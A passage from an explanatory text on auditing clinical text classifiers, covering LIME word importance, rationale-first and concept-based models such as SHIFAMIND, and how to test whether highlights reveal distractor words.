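The type of edit also matters. When Tung and colleagues replaced ten words of the book review with synonyms, including all four of LIME's top words, the classifier remained 99.9% confident that the review was negative. They describe the prediction as robust but still untrustworthy, but LIME may instead have overstated the importance of those words. The garage door review is better evidence because there the words changed the prediction in a new text.

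### Models that come with their own reasons

Some developers try to avoid the problem of faithfulness by building the explanation into the model. In a rationale-first model, one part selects passages and another predicts the label from those passages alone. But the first part receives the whole text and may select a distractor, such as the sentence about the mother's depression. The model therefore needs the same insertion tests as any other, and the tester can also record how often it selects the distractor.

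Other models predict a list of medical concepts and then infer the diagnosis from them. This makes every step visible but can discard too much information. In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) tested such a model on 50 common diagnosis codes, using discharge summaries from about 114,000 hospital admissions. With 160 concepts, such as fever and insulin, its macro F1 was only 0.164. Sved and Lu's own design reached 0.712, about the same as the best conventional system.

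The improvement weakened the explanation. One component of SHIFAMIND scores the 160 concepts for clinicians to inspect, but the diagnosis does not depend on those scores. Another component applies 160 learned queries to the note, each initially tied to a concept, and averages the results. The model then strengthens or weakens parts of that average according to a summary of the whole note, and predicts the diagnosis from the result. A high score for "insulin" beside a diagnosis of diabetes is therefore a plausible explanation, but the score did not affect the prediction.

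The way the concept scores are trained could also hide a distractor. Sved and Lu labelled a concept as present when its name appeared in the note without a negation such as "denies". A rule that checks only for negation would count the mother's diabetes as the patient's. The rule also marks an average of about 25 concepts per note as present, so a clinician will often find one that fits the diagnosis, whatever the model used.

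### When to trust a highlight

Highlights are most useful for deciding what to test. An auditor can collect the words that most often receive high scores across thousands of notes and ask clinicians to sort them, much as the Strasbourg expert sorted the words found by decision trees. The auditor can then test the words clinicians judge irrelevant by inserting and deleting them, with neutral filler and paired scoring as in any other distractor test. A word that changes the label in this test is a confirmed problem, even if the method used to find it was unreliable.

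Before starting, the auditor should check that the highlighting method works on the classifier. If the hospital can retrain the model, the auditor can use Bastings and colleagues' procedure. The auditor plants a shortcut in a copy of the training data, retrains the model on that copy, and checks whether the method highlights the shortcut. The shortcut should preferably be of the kind under suspicion, such as a mention of a relative together with an illness. If the method misses the planted shortcut, its highlights on the real classifier aren't reliable enough to justify a clinician's review.

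Highlights are a poor way to look for features that are not words, such as the length of a document or the distance between two names. They also can't show whether the classifier has connected a relevant word with the patient. A clinician would hope to see "depression" highlighted, but the highlight would look the same if the classifier responded to the word anywhere in the note. To find out, the tester has to edit the note so that the patient's mother has the illness instead, and see whether the label changes.
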